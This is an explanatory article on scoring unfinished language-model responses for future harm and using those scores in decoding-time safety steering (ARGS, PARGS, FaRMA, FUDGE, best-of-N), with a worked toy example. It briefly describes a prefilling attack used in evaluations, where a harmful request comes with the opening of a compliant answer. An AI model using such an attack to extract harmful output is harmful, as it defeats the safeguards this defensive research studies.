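# Estimating future harm from partial text when steering language model output

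## What it means to score an unfinished response for harm

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a prompt, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special token that ends the response. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, but some still get through. One remedy is more training, but Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write that it is expensive, can damage the model's other abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Another remedy, decoding-time steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a score for the text so far to alter the choice of tokens while the model writes.

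Scoring an unfinished response for harm is difficult when the harm appears only near the end, though earlier choices may have made it likely. A score can help avoid this late harm only if it is a forecast of text that has not been written yet.

### Writing and steering one token at a time

The base model is the model that a method steers, and a prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. The base model's probability for a whole response is a product with one factor per token, as in the set-up of Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*:

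p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(last token | everything before it)

Steering changes the next-token probabilities as the model writes. Each probability depends on all the tokens before it, so a different token at position 10 also changes the probabilities at position 11 and every later position. Methods use the harm score differently (some reweight tokens, some reject them, and some carry several drafts), but they all need a score for the prefix, the text written so far.

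A service could avoid scoring unfinished responses by checking only finished ones. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in a product that shows text as the model writes it, this means users either wait until the check is over or see text that it may later flag as harmful.

The checker is a harm judge, a classifier or model that labels a finished response safe (1) or harmful (0). If it gets a partial response, it still returns a number, but it is unclear whether that number describes the text so far or the response it will become. The judge was not trained to assess either from partial text.

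*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows how poorly reward models can score unfinished responses. These are networks that learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the preferred one a higher score. Nikulkov trained them from seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time when the responses were finished, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where chance is 50%. The usual training method uses only the score on the last token, so it doesn't directly train the earlier scores. When Nikulkov added two terms to the training objective that pull the earlier scores towards the final one, the best model reached 89% at the halfway point, which shows that the first halves contained enough information to do much better than chance.

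*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports some contrary evidence. On 50 prompts, an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses correlated with its final scores, and more strongly as the text grew. Some of that increase is automatic, because the partial text gets closer to the full text. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between prompts, since some prompts draw low scores whatever the response. Nikulkov's test avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt, which is also the comparison that matters for steering. Both tests concern general quality, though, and harm may be easier or harder to detect halfway through a response.

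### The value of a prefix

A better-defined question is what would happen if the base model simply carried on. The value of a prefix is the average of the judge's label over all the ways in which the base model could complete it, each weighted by its probability:

V(prefix) = sum over continuations of p(continuation | prefix) × label(prefix + continuation)

Because the label is 0 or 1, the average is the probability that the judge will call the finished response safe. Einbinder and colleagues define the value this way, and future harm is one minus that value. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability that continuing from the current point ends in an unsafe response.

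The value depends on the text so far and, as Nikulkov stresses, on which model writes the rest. The same sentence may be safe if one model continues it and risky if another does. Kavumba and colleagues estimate future harm with continuations from a mixture of four models, which is sensible for a monitor that has to work with many models but doesn't give quite the right value for any one of them. The value also depends on the judge, including the judge's mistakes. Finally, it applies to the case where steering stops now. If a method keeps intervening, the actual chance of a safe ending will usually be different.

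Computing the value exactly is impractical for real text. Even with only two plausible tokens at each step, there are about 10^15 possible continuations after 50 steps. In practice, one can estimate the value by sampling continuations, called rollouts, from the base model and counting how many end safely, or by training a predictor to estimate it from the prefix.

### A small example with exact values

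This invented example is small enough to calculate in full. A user prompts the base model for a story, and the model writes opening A or opening B, each with probability 0.5. In A, a chemist might take on an apprentice; in B, the same chemist might leave for a holiday. The model then writes a middle part, which contains no harmful words and neither does the opening. With probability 0.4 after A and 0.02 after B, the middle part is one that only harmful endings can follow, such as the chemist promising to dictate a recipe step by step. Every ending is safe after any other middle part.

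We calculate the values backward from the end. After the middle, the value is 0 or 1 because the outcome is settled. After A, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and after B, it is 0.98. At the start, it is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79.

| Text so far | Chance under the base model | Value | Harmful words so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 0.79 | none |
| Opening A | 0.50 | 0.60 | none |
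| Opening B | 0.50 | 0.98 | none |
| A, then a harmless middle | 0.30 | 1 | none |
| A, then a middle that leads to harm | 0.20 | 0 | none |
| B, then a harmless middle | 0.49 | 1 | none |
| B, then a middle that leads to harm | 0.01 | 0 | none |

Without steering, 21% of responses are harmful, and about 95% of those begin with A (0.20 out of 0.21).

### How the value moves as the text grows

The calculation for the start used only the values one step later. This works for any prefix, because averaging over all continuations is the same as averaging first over the next token and then over whatever follows it:

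V(prefix) = sum over next tokens of p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives the same recursion, up to a constant, for more general scores. The recursion implies that as the base model generates a response, the true value stays the same on average from each step to the next. In the example, it goes from 0.79 to either 0.60 or 0.98, which average 0.79. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

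The true value therefore does not drift in a predictable direction. If an observer could tell in advance that a score would fall on average over the next sentence, the score should already have been lower, so it was not the true value. The true value changes only when the text gives new information about how the response will end, so a token that was certain to appear leaves it unchanged.

We can also calculate how much of the uncertainty about the final label each part of the response resolves. At the start, the variance of the label is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166. For a martingale, the average squared changes at each step add up to exactly this variance. The opening accounts for 0.036 of it (22%), the middle for 0.130 (78%), and the ending for none. In this example, the label is therefore settled before the first harmful word, which is an extreme but not absurd case of late harm.

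None of this shows where expected harm changes in real text, since a martingale could fluctuate at every token. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how the probabilities of a model's final answers change as it reasons through 100 multiple-choice questions. At every token of a response (every sentence, for a second model), they took each plausible next token, had the model finish the text 200 times, and recorded the final answers. The probabilities stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few forking points, sometimes within a single token. Most of the fluctuation seen with fewer samples was sampling noise. The study covers two models of 8 billion parameters and fairly short texts, and its outcomes are answers to exam questions, so it is only a guess that harm behaves the same way. If it does, a harm score should change mainly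 at a few points, and it needs to be accurate there.

The martingale property belongs to the base model's own writing. Under successful steering, the average value climbs.

### Three reasons for missing late harm

Suppose a prefix gets a value of 0.9 and the response turns out harmful. The score may have been right. A correct value of 0.9 means that one response in ten from that prefix ends in harm, and this was the one. The outcome was still open, and no better reading of the prefix could have settled it. Real prefixes can be open in this sense. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a monitor for unsafe output, picks out 16 prefixes that were still safe and from which three to five of eight continuations became unsafe. (The selection was deliberate, so it does not show how common they are.)

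One harmful ending is weak evidence that a prefix's score was wrong, and the label of a finished response does not give the value of its prefixes. Kavumba and colleagues warn against copying the final label back onto every earlier prefix, since this would mark an opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever it started an unsafe response. Scores should instead be tested over many prefixes. They are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the prefixes that score 0.9 end safely.

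Calibration alone is a weak test. In the example, a score of 0.79 after both openings would be perfectly calibrated, because 79% of the responses do end safely, but it would not help in choosing between A and B. It is therefore useful that Huang and colleagues also report the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the share of sampled continuations that end unsafely. Scoring both openings 0.79 would give a Brier score of 0.036 against the true values, whereas exact predictions would give zero.

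The estimate may also be wrong. If the score after opening A is 0.95 when the value is 0.60, the method will let A through too often. More samples, better training data or a larger predictor could reduce the error. Even Nikulkov's improved reward models only approximate the average they are meant to estimate, and their errors are larger for shorter prefixes, where a warning about late harm would be most useful.

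A score may instead measure the harm already visible in the text. Kavumba and colleagues note that a detector of this kind may still return "safe" for the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" because no violation has appeared yet, even though the expected harm of the likely continuations is high. In the invented story, even a perfectly accurate visible-harm score would show no harm in any row of the table, including the two rows where the value is 0.

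Published comparisons do not always distinguish a wrong estimate from a score that measures something else. Huang and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.014 for their own predictor in one setting and 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of the streaming monitors they tested there. But Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to find the point at which a response has already become unsafe, so part of the gap is probably a difference in purpose. In practice, detecting present harm and predicting future harm overlap. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, still-safe prefixes with higher unsafety scores had a larger share of unsafe continuations. Text that leads to harm often looks a little suspicious beforehand, but it doesn't have to, and a score can rise with the risk without being a probability of harm.

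### What steering aims at

Steering needs a goal as well as a score, and the usual goal is a target distribution over whole responses. Avoiding harm is not enough, because a program that answered every prompt with the same refusal would achieve it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the target by multiplying the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescaling so that the total is 1. If the reward is 1 for safe responses and 0 for harmful ones, and the factor is the reward itself, harmful responses get probability 0 and safe ones keep their relative odds. The target is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being safe. With graded rewards, the factor is often an exponential of the reward, which favours better responses without excluding the rest.

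For the invented story, safe responses make up 0.79 of the total, with 0.30 opening with A and 0.49 with B. So 0.30 / 0.79 = 38% of safe responses open with A and 62% with B. Opening A carries twenty times the risk of B, but a method that never used it would lose more than a third of the stories in the target.

The value is what connects this goal for whole responses to the choice of one token. The explainer *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* derives the link from Bayes' rule. In the case of a safe-or-harmful label it reads:

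target probability of a token = base probability × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

For opening A this gives 0.5 × 0.60 / 0.79 = 0.38, as before. After A, a harmless middle gets 0.6 × 1 / 0.60 = 1, so the risky opening is still possible under the target, but the middle that would make it harmful has probability 0. With the true value, a program could sample from the target exactly, one token at a time, without going back. Rohatgi and colleagues make this point and add that the true value is typically intractable to compute, so methods use an approximation.

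### Bias, variance and distance from the target

An estimate's bias is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance measures the spread between repetitions. The fraction of safe endings among n independent continuations from the base model has no bias, as long as each continuation runs to its end, and its variance is V(1 − V)/n. Huang and colleagues use 16 continuations for each prefix. After opening A, that would give a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.12. After opening B, the typical error would be 0.035, but 72% of the time all 16 continuations would be safe and the estimate would be exactly 1, implying no risk. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many continuations. Bigelow and colleagues closely confirmed this relationship in their data.

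The estimates can also be biased in other ways. Huang and colleagues cap each continuation at 512 tokens, so they miss any harm that would come later, and long responses with late harm look safer than they are. If a different model writes the continuations, the estimate reflects that model's habits. A trained predictor gives the same answer every time for the same prefix, so it can look reliable while being wrong in the same direction on every run.

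Bias and variance also describe a method's output. The output is biased if, over very many runs, the responses follow a distribution other than the target. Its variance is how much results, such as the share of harmful responses per batch, differ from one run to another. Neither follows directly from the error in the score, because a method can amplify or dampen that error.

A common measure of bias in the output is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, and it runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcomes in common. In the example, the distance between the base model and the target is 0.21, because the base model produces harmful responses 21% of the time and the target never does. For the openings alone,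 the distance is 0.12 (50% against 38%). The program that always refuses would have a harm rate of zero and a distance close to 1, unless the base model mostly refused too.

### Best-of-N, which needs no score for prefixes

Best-of-N is the simplest method to compare against. The base model writes N complete responses independently, a judge or reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring response. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the method's advantages include requiring no extra training and working with almost any model.

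In the example, with four responses and a judge that makes no mistakes, the method fails only if all four responses are harmful. The probability of that is 0.21 to the fourth power, or about 0.19%, compared with 21% for a single response. If the method chooses at random among the safe responses, the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target is only 0.0019. The judge reads complete responses, so it doesn't have to predict harm that appears late. However, the method must generate four full responses for every answer, and the user sees nothing until the judge has read them.

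The figure leans heavily on the perfect judge. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied what happens without one, for problems with right and wrong answers. With a perfect selector, failures fall exponentially as N grows. With an imperfect one they may fall more slowly, or start to rise. Taking the highest score out of many means taking an extreme, and if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right ones, the most extreme score will sooner or later belong to a wrong answer, even when right answers score higher on average. For scores that follow bell curves, Yano and colleagues put the crossover at roughly

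N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by half a point, the estimate is about seven responses. This is a rough scale rather than the best choice of N, but it is low enough to matter in practice. Harm judges could fail in the same way if they give a few harmful responses exceptionally safe scores.

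Best-of-N also needs a base model that produces safe responses reasonably often. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy case in which each token is a, b or c with equal probability, and a response passes only if it contains no c. At 20 tokens, about 0.03% of responses pass, and the best of four would fail 99.9% of the time. A program with the true value of each prefix would never pick c and finish in 20 steps.

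## Greedy search guided by a reward model trained on finished responses

Best-of-N applies a reward model only to finished responses, so it discards most of the text it generates. The same reward model can instead score the text while the base model is still writing, so that the scores influence each token. *ARGS* ("alignment as reward-guided search"; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proposed an early and influential version of this approach. It is a useful first case because it applies a score meant for finished text to prefixes without changing the score. Newer methods have overtaken it, but researchers still use it as a baseline.

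### One step of ARGS

The base model first lists its k most probable next tokens. The program appends each of them to the prefix in turn, and the reward model scores the k extended prefixes. The program then combines that score with the base model's own preference:

combined score(token) = log p(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token)

Here r is the reward model's score and w is a weight that the user sets. Suppose one candidate token has probability 0.6 and another has 0.06. Their log probabilities differ by 2.3, so with w = 1.5, greedy search picks the less likely token over the other only if its reward is more than about 1.5 points higher.

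Khanov and colleagues describe two ways to choose the next token. ARGS-greedy, a form of greedy guided decoding, appends the token with the highest combined score at each step. ARGS-stochastic draws one of the k candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the combined score divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies each base probability by exp(w × r), which is a form of token reweighting.

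The ideal rule multiplies each base probability by the value of the resulting prefix. ARGS-stochastic would match it (apart from dropping all but k tokens) if exp(w × r) were proportional to the value. The reward model's score for a prefix would then have to track the logarithm of the probability of a safe ending. But the reward model learns from pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, by minimising

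loss = −log σ( r(better response) − r(worse response) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This pushes the scores of the two finished responses apart, and no term in it mentions a prefix.

### How well it worked

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They used a LLaMA base model with 7 billion parameters and a reward model that picked the preferred response in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With k = 10, w = 1.5 and responses of up to 128 tokens, ARGS-greedy raised the average reward by 19.6% over ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the same reward model both guided and scored the responses. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated ARGS better than or equal to greedy decoding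 on 64% of prompts, but better than or equal to two common random sampling methods on only 54% to 55%.

As Khanov and colleagues raised w, the weight on the reward, the average reward of the finished responses rose and then fell. They suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards at the expense of the whole response. This is what one would expect if high-scoring prefixes did not reliably lead to high-scoring responses.

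ARGS did worse in later tests by other groups. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) ran ARGS on 300 HH-RLHF prompts with the original base and reward models. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs. GPT-4 preferred ARGS in 24% of cases and DPO in 71%. In a separate experiment with other models, Xu and colleagues noticed that ARGS often produced gibberish as the responses got longer.

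In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers under a prefilling attack, which supplies a harmful request together with the first words of a compliant answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without steering gave harmful answers 54.0% of the time. ARGS-greedy with a strong modern reward model reduced this to 43.1%, and best-of-64 with the same reward model reduced it to 34.3%. ARGS also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the unsteered model (4% against 6%), so its improvement did not come from refusing everything. With a smaller base model and a weaker reward model, the harm rate was 67.8% without steering, 64.8% with ARGS and 65.9% with best-of-64, so neither method helped much.

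ARGS therefore reduces harm when the reward model is good. In this test, however, the request was openly harmful and the answer had already begun to comply, so the reward model had clear evidence of harm from the first token. Harm that appears only later in a response should be harder to predict. ARGS was also slow. In the same study, it took 212 minutes on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, while generating 64 complete responses to each prompt took 201 minutes. This is partly because ARGS calls the reward model k times for every token.

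### Why a prefix can get any score

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses may assign any score to a prefix. This is a theoretical reason to doubt that such a model can guide greedy search reliably.

The argument is short. Think of the score of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens:

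r(response) = contribution of token 1 + contribution of token 2 + … + contribution of last token

The score of a prefix is the sum of the contributions so far. Training constrains only the complete sum, because the loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. Many sets of contributions give the same total. If a response should score 5, the contributions could be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) or even (100, −100, 0, 0, 5), all with the same training loss.

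Rashid and colleagues single out the case in which every prefix scores zero and only the finished response receives its full score. This reward model could rank finished responses perfectly. In ARGS-stochastic, though, all the candidates would have the same reward at every step except the last, so the program would reproduce the base model's probabilities until one token remained. By then, the response would already contain the harmful text. Best-of-N would work well with the same reward model.

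The theorem describes what the training objective permits, and a real network may behave differently. A network uses the same weights for short and long texts, so what it learns about finished responses carries over to prefixes to some extent. It has also been trained on short finished responses, and it may score a prefix as if it were one of those. The score would then estimate how good the response would be if it ended there, which is close to a visible-harm score. The score can also depend on where the text is cut off. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which steers models that describe images, points out that a reward model may mark down a better partial response merely because it stops in the middle of a word. Its method therefore compares longer chunks of text instead of single tokens.

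Rashid and colleagues ran a small check of how arbitrary the scores are in practice, using 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs at a quarter of their length, ten at half and ten at three quarters, and left ten whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. A single changed answer would move any of these figures by ten points or more, and people may be poor at guessing how a summary will turn out. But in Nikulkov's much larger test, seven reward models also did little better than chance on the first halves of responses.

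### Training on prefixes with inherited labels

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and keep the original labels, so the beginning of the better response counts as better. The loss is the same as before, applied to the shortened texts. The resulting method, PARGS, normally samples tokens instead of taking the best one.

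Inheriting labels looks like a mistake, since the beginning of a bad response may be perfectly good. But it can work on average. If a particular prefix appears many times in the data, sometimes leading to winners and sometimes to losers, the conflicting labels push its score to a compromise. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores satisfy

σ( r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2) ) = probability that the response continuing prefix 1 beats the one continuing prefix 2

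The score is then a forecast, and in principle it can reflect harm that appears late in a response. But the probability refers to the responses in the preference dataset, which other models or people may have written, so it is not the value of the prefix under the base model. In a real dataset, almost every prefix longer than a few words appears only once, so the network has to estimate the compromise by generalising from similar texts.

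The experiments gave mixed results. Rashid and colleagues scored 100 responses per method with a separate reward model for finished text, and took the best of ten for best-of-N:

| Task | Base model | ARGS | PARGS | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

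PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where the reward model was a little under half the size of the base model. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the three tasks chosen for harmlessness, PARGS scored 0.09 higher than ARGS, but with standard errors of about 0.19 and p = 0.46, this is not evidence of an improvement. Best-of-10 scored far higher than both on HH-RLHF, although its reward model was trained only on finished responses. The reward model for this task was about 20 times smaller than the base model, which may partly explain these results.

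Even perfect scores of this kind would not make PARGS sample from the usual target distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two distributions, one favoring good prefixes of the current length and the other favoring good prefixes one token shorter. These two distributions do not come from a single distribution over whole responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the method avoids summing over all continuations.

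A year later, largely the same group criticised its own remedy. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, constructed a case with only three comparisons. Call the four responses Best, Second, Third and Fourth. Best, Third and Fourth all start with the same prefix, while Second differs from them in the last token of that prefix. The dataset contains these pairs:

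- Best beats Second
- Second beats Third
- Second beats Fourth

When prefixes inherit the labels of their full responses, Best's prefix wins one of its three comparisons against Second's prefix. The trained scores therefore satisfy σ(difference) = 1/3, so Best's prefix scores 0.69 points lower. A greedy search would choose the other token and could not reach the best response.

If the base model also continues that prefix with Third or Fourth two times out of three, the low score is justified for a method that lets the base model write the rest. The score is misleading if the dataset contains a larger share of bad continuations than the base model would write, or if later steering would have found Best anyway. The 2025 paper treats the score as misleading and makes a similar objection to values learned from the base model's own continuations.

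Its replacement, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the best response that could follow it:

V(prefix) = maximum over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

FaRMA's recursion uses a maximum where the recursion for the true value uses an average. Its reward model also scores every possible next token in one call, which makes it much faster. For 100 summaries, ARGS took 32 minutes and FaRMA took 5. The average rewards were 1.46 for ARGS, 1.56 for PARGS and 2.05 for FaRMA. On dialogue the order was the same (1.41, 1.63 and 1.80), but with 50 samples and standard errors near 0.18, the differences could be due to chance.

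A maximum does little to separate risky prefixes from safe ones when harm comes late, because almost any prefix has some safe ending, even if only one where the text breaks off with an apology. In the story about the chemist, openings A and B would both score 1, since a harmless middle can follow either. A program with these exact scores could still avoid harm by rejecting the dangerous middle when it came up, but the opening's score would give no warning, so avoiding harm would depend entirely on the later score being right.

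*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on prefixes, but uses a reward model for finished responses as a reference and removes training samples whose scores are inconsistent. This should reduce the noise from inherited labels, but it could also remove the pairs from which a model could learn about late harm, where the better-looking beginning led to the worse response.

Xu and colleagues instead restrict the form of the reward. In GenARM, the reward of a response is the log-probability that a second language model gives it, which is a sum of one term per token. The second model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so the early terms can no longer take arbitrary values. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can still be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. In their tests, GenARM beat ARGS 65% to 26% and performed about as well as DPO. However, its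 early terms still reflect how the second model would continue the response, and the base model may continue it differently.

Nikulkov's retrained reward model illustrates how a good prefix score behaves. Asked for the capital of Italy, the answer "Rome" gets a high score. If the response continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score first drops, then partly recovers once the extra claim turns out to be correct. If it continues with "The City of Love", the score falls. The first drop comes before any mistake, when the response has only made one possible. A harm score would need to react in the same way when a chemist starts to explain a procedure.

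### What a correlation between partial and final scores can show

The main empirical reply to this criticism is that ordinary reward models seem to work on partial text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, mentioned earlier for its test on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, generates each response in four blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the best-scoring candidate for each block. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Using a different model and dataset, *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens and the final reward. Some of its responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.

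*Adaptive Blockwise Search* also provides evidence that early scores are useful for steering. It compares schedules with the same total budget but different numbers of candidates per block. On a set of harmful questions, schedules that tried more candidates early beat those that tried more late for all eight models. For Llama-2-7B, GPT-4.1 judged the steered response less harmful than the unsteered one in 85% of cases with early-heavy schedules and 78% with late-heavy ones. These results would be hard to explain if the early scores were arbitrary.

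The correlations are easier to explain if the harm was visible early. A response to an openly harmful question usually refuses or complies within the first sentence or two. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* acknowledges that a plot twist in a story may call for more effort at the end. Another weakness of the correlations is that they average over all responses, and late harm may affect very few of them.

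A small calculation shows how little a high correlation guarantees. Suppose partial scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 99 responses in 100 finish with exactly the score they had at the three-quarter mark. The remaining one turns harmful in the last quarter and loses 2.5 points, and the partial score contains no hint of which one it will be. The correlation between partial and final scores is then

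1 / √(1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 2.5²) = 0.97

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* found this same figure after three blocks, but here the partial score misses every case of late harm. A test with 50 such responses would have a 61% chance of including no late harm.

A low correlation is also weak evidence about a score's quality. In the chemist story, the exact value after the opening correlates at only 0.47 with the final label, and no score could do better at that point, because the middle part largely determines the outcome. A more informative test would take several responses to one prompt, cut them before any harm is visible, and check whether the ones that ended in harm had lower scores. The two correlation studies do not separate out these cases.

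### Greedy choice and token reweighting in the chemist story

The running example shows how the choice of score affects the output. Openings A and B are equally likely. A dangerous middle follows A 40% of the time and B 2% of the time, and it always leads to harm.

To keep the arithmetic simple, greedy choice here takes the option with the highest score and samples from the base model when scores are equal. ARGS-greedy would instead break ties by taking the most probable token, but the result can't be worked out in this example because each "middle" stands for many different texts. Token reweighting multiplies the base probabilities by the score itself. The distance in the table is the total variation distance from the target, computed over the combinations of opening and middle.

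| Score used | Harm, greedy | Distance, greedy | Harm, reweighting | Distance, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm only | 21% | 0.21 | 21% | 0.21 |
| Exact values | 0% | 0.38 | 0% | 0 |
| Right about openings, same for all middles | 2% | 0.38 | 16.4% | 0.16 |
| Misleading: A 1.0, B 0.5, same for all middles | 40% | 0.62 | 27.3% | 0.29 |

Steering with a visible-harm score has no effect. Both openings and both kinds of middle look harmless, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. When the text reaches a harmful ending, all the available endings are harmful, so multiplying their probabilities by the same small number changes nothing after rescaling. The reward model that scores zero until the last token would fail in the same way.

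With exact values, greedy choice avoids harm in general, not only in this example. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one step later, so at least one next token has a value that is no lower. As long as the k candidates include such a token, picking the best one never reduces the value. A value that starts above 0 therefore can't end at 0, and a finished response with a value above 0 is safe. But greedy choice never opens with A, although 38% of the stories in the target do. Its output is further from the target than the unsteered base model's, at 0.38 against 0.21. Real greedy decoding would write the same story every time, which would put the distance close to 1.

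The third row is less intuitive. The score is exactly right about the openings, yet token reweighting still produces 16.4% harm:

0.38 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.02 = 0.164

Reweighting keeps A at 38% because that is its share among safe stories. This is appropriate only if a later step removes the dangerous middles that follow A, and here the score for middles doesn't help remove them. Greedy choice gets down to 2% because it avoids A altogether. Its bias away from the target happens to protect against the missing information about middles, so someone who cared only about harm might prefer it, provided the score ranks the openings correctly.

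In the last row it doesn't. Perhaps opening A is better written, or resembles text that raters liked. Greedy choice always picks A and produces harm 40% of the time, nearly double the rate without steering. Reweighting also increases harm, but by less, because it picks A only two times out of three.

The score doesn't have to be badly wrong for this to happen. If the scores were 0.80 for A and 0.79 for B, reweighting would produce 21.1% harm, almost the same as the base model, while greedy choice would still produce 40%. When the base model has no preference between two options, greedy choice depends only on which score is higher, however small the gap. A long response can involve hundreds of these choices, and small errors can accumulate.

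Greedy choice has this bias but very little variance. ARGS-greedy has no random step, so it returns the same response every time it is given the same prompt. ARGS-stochastic gives more varied text, and in tests by Khanov and colleagues its average reward was only slightly lower, at 6.56 against 6.87. The consistency of the greedy version helps users who want repeatable answers, but it makes errors harder to notice. If the score wrongly favours a prefix that leads to harm later in the response, a developer who repeats one prompt ten times sees the same response ten times, whether harmful or safe.

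## Learning a prefix's value from sampled continuations

ARGS guides a model with scores from a reward model that was not trained on unfinished text. A more direct approach is to collect many responses from the base model, label how each one ended, and train a predictor to forecast that label from the beginning of the response. Yang and Klein (2021) developed this approach in *FUDGE* to control rhyme, topic and formality. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) connected it to reinforcement learning in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* and applied it to helpful and harmless dialogue. In reinforcement learning, a forecast of future reward is called a value function.

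Researchers still use this approach, now with more data and larger models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor on 2.5 million attempts at mathematics problems. Einbinder and colleagues apply the approach to safety, training a small network to predict from the base model's internal activations whether the finished response will be safe.

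### From finished responses to a predictor

The base model first writes complete responses to many prompts, and the harm judge labels each one. A program then takes every prefix of each response, one ending at each token, and gives it the label of the whole response. The predictor learns to estimate that label from the prefix alone.

As with the inherited labels in PARGS, each label is only one noisy sample of how the prefix can end, and the predictor has to fit the average of many samples. If the predictor gives a prefix the score q, and the true value is V, the expected squared error against the final label is

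(q − V)² + V(1 − V)

The second term is the randomness of the ending, which doesn't depend on q, so the error is smallest when q equals V. In the chemist story, opening A is labeled 1 in 60% of responses and 0 in 40%, so the best score is 0.60. The cross-entropy loss, which classifiers normally use, is also smallest when q equals V.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that training on the noisy labels adjusts the predictor, on average, just as training on the unknown true values would, as long as the base model wrote the responses. With enough data and a flexible enough predictor, the scores approach the true values. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that in practice the data are finite, the network may be unable to represent the true values, and training may stop short of the best fit.

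A 300-token response gives 300 training examples but only one independent outcome, so counting examples overstates the amount of data. If one response in a thousand ends in late harm, 10,000 responses contain about ten harmful endings, no matter how many prefixes the program takes from them.

### Choosing tokens or blocks with the score

FUDGE multiplies each next token's base probability by the predicted probability of the desired ending, then rescales. This is token reweighting with the ideal rule, except that Yang and Klein consider only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. Mudgal and colleagues instead multiply by exp(λ × value), where λ sets the strength of the steering. Their rule gives the best trade-off at each step between a higher expected value and staying close to the base model, but it doesn't sample from the base model conditioned on safety. The chemist story shows the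 difference when all the values are exact:

| Factor applied to each base probability | Share opening with A | Harm | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | 38% | 0% | 0 |
| exp(value) | 41% | 8.4% | 0.08 |
| exp(5 × value) | 13% | 0.07% | 0.25 |

With a small λ, dangerous middles remain fairly likely, because exp(0) is not zero. A large λ almost eliminates them, but it also almost eliminates opening A, so the output ends up further from the target than the base model, whose distance is 0.21.

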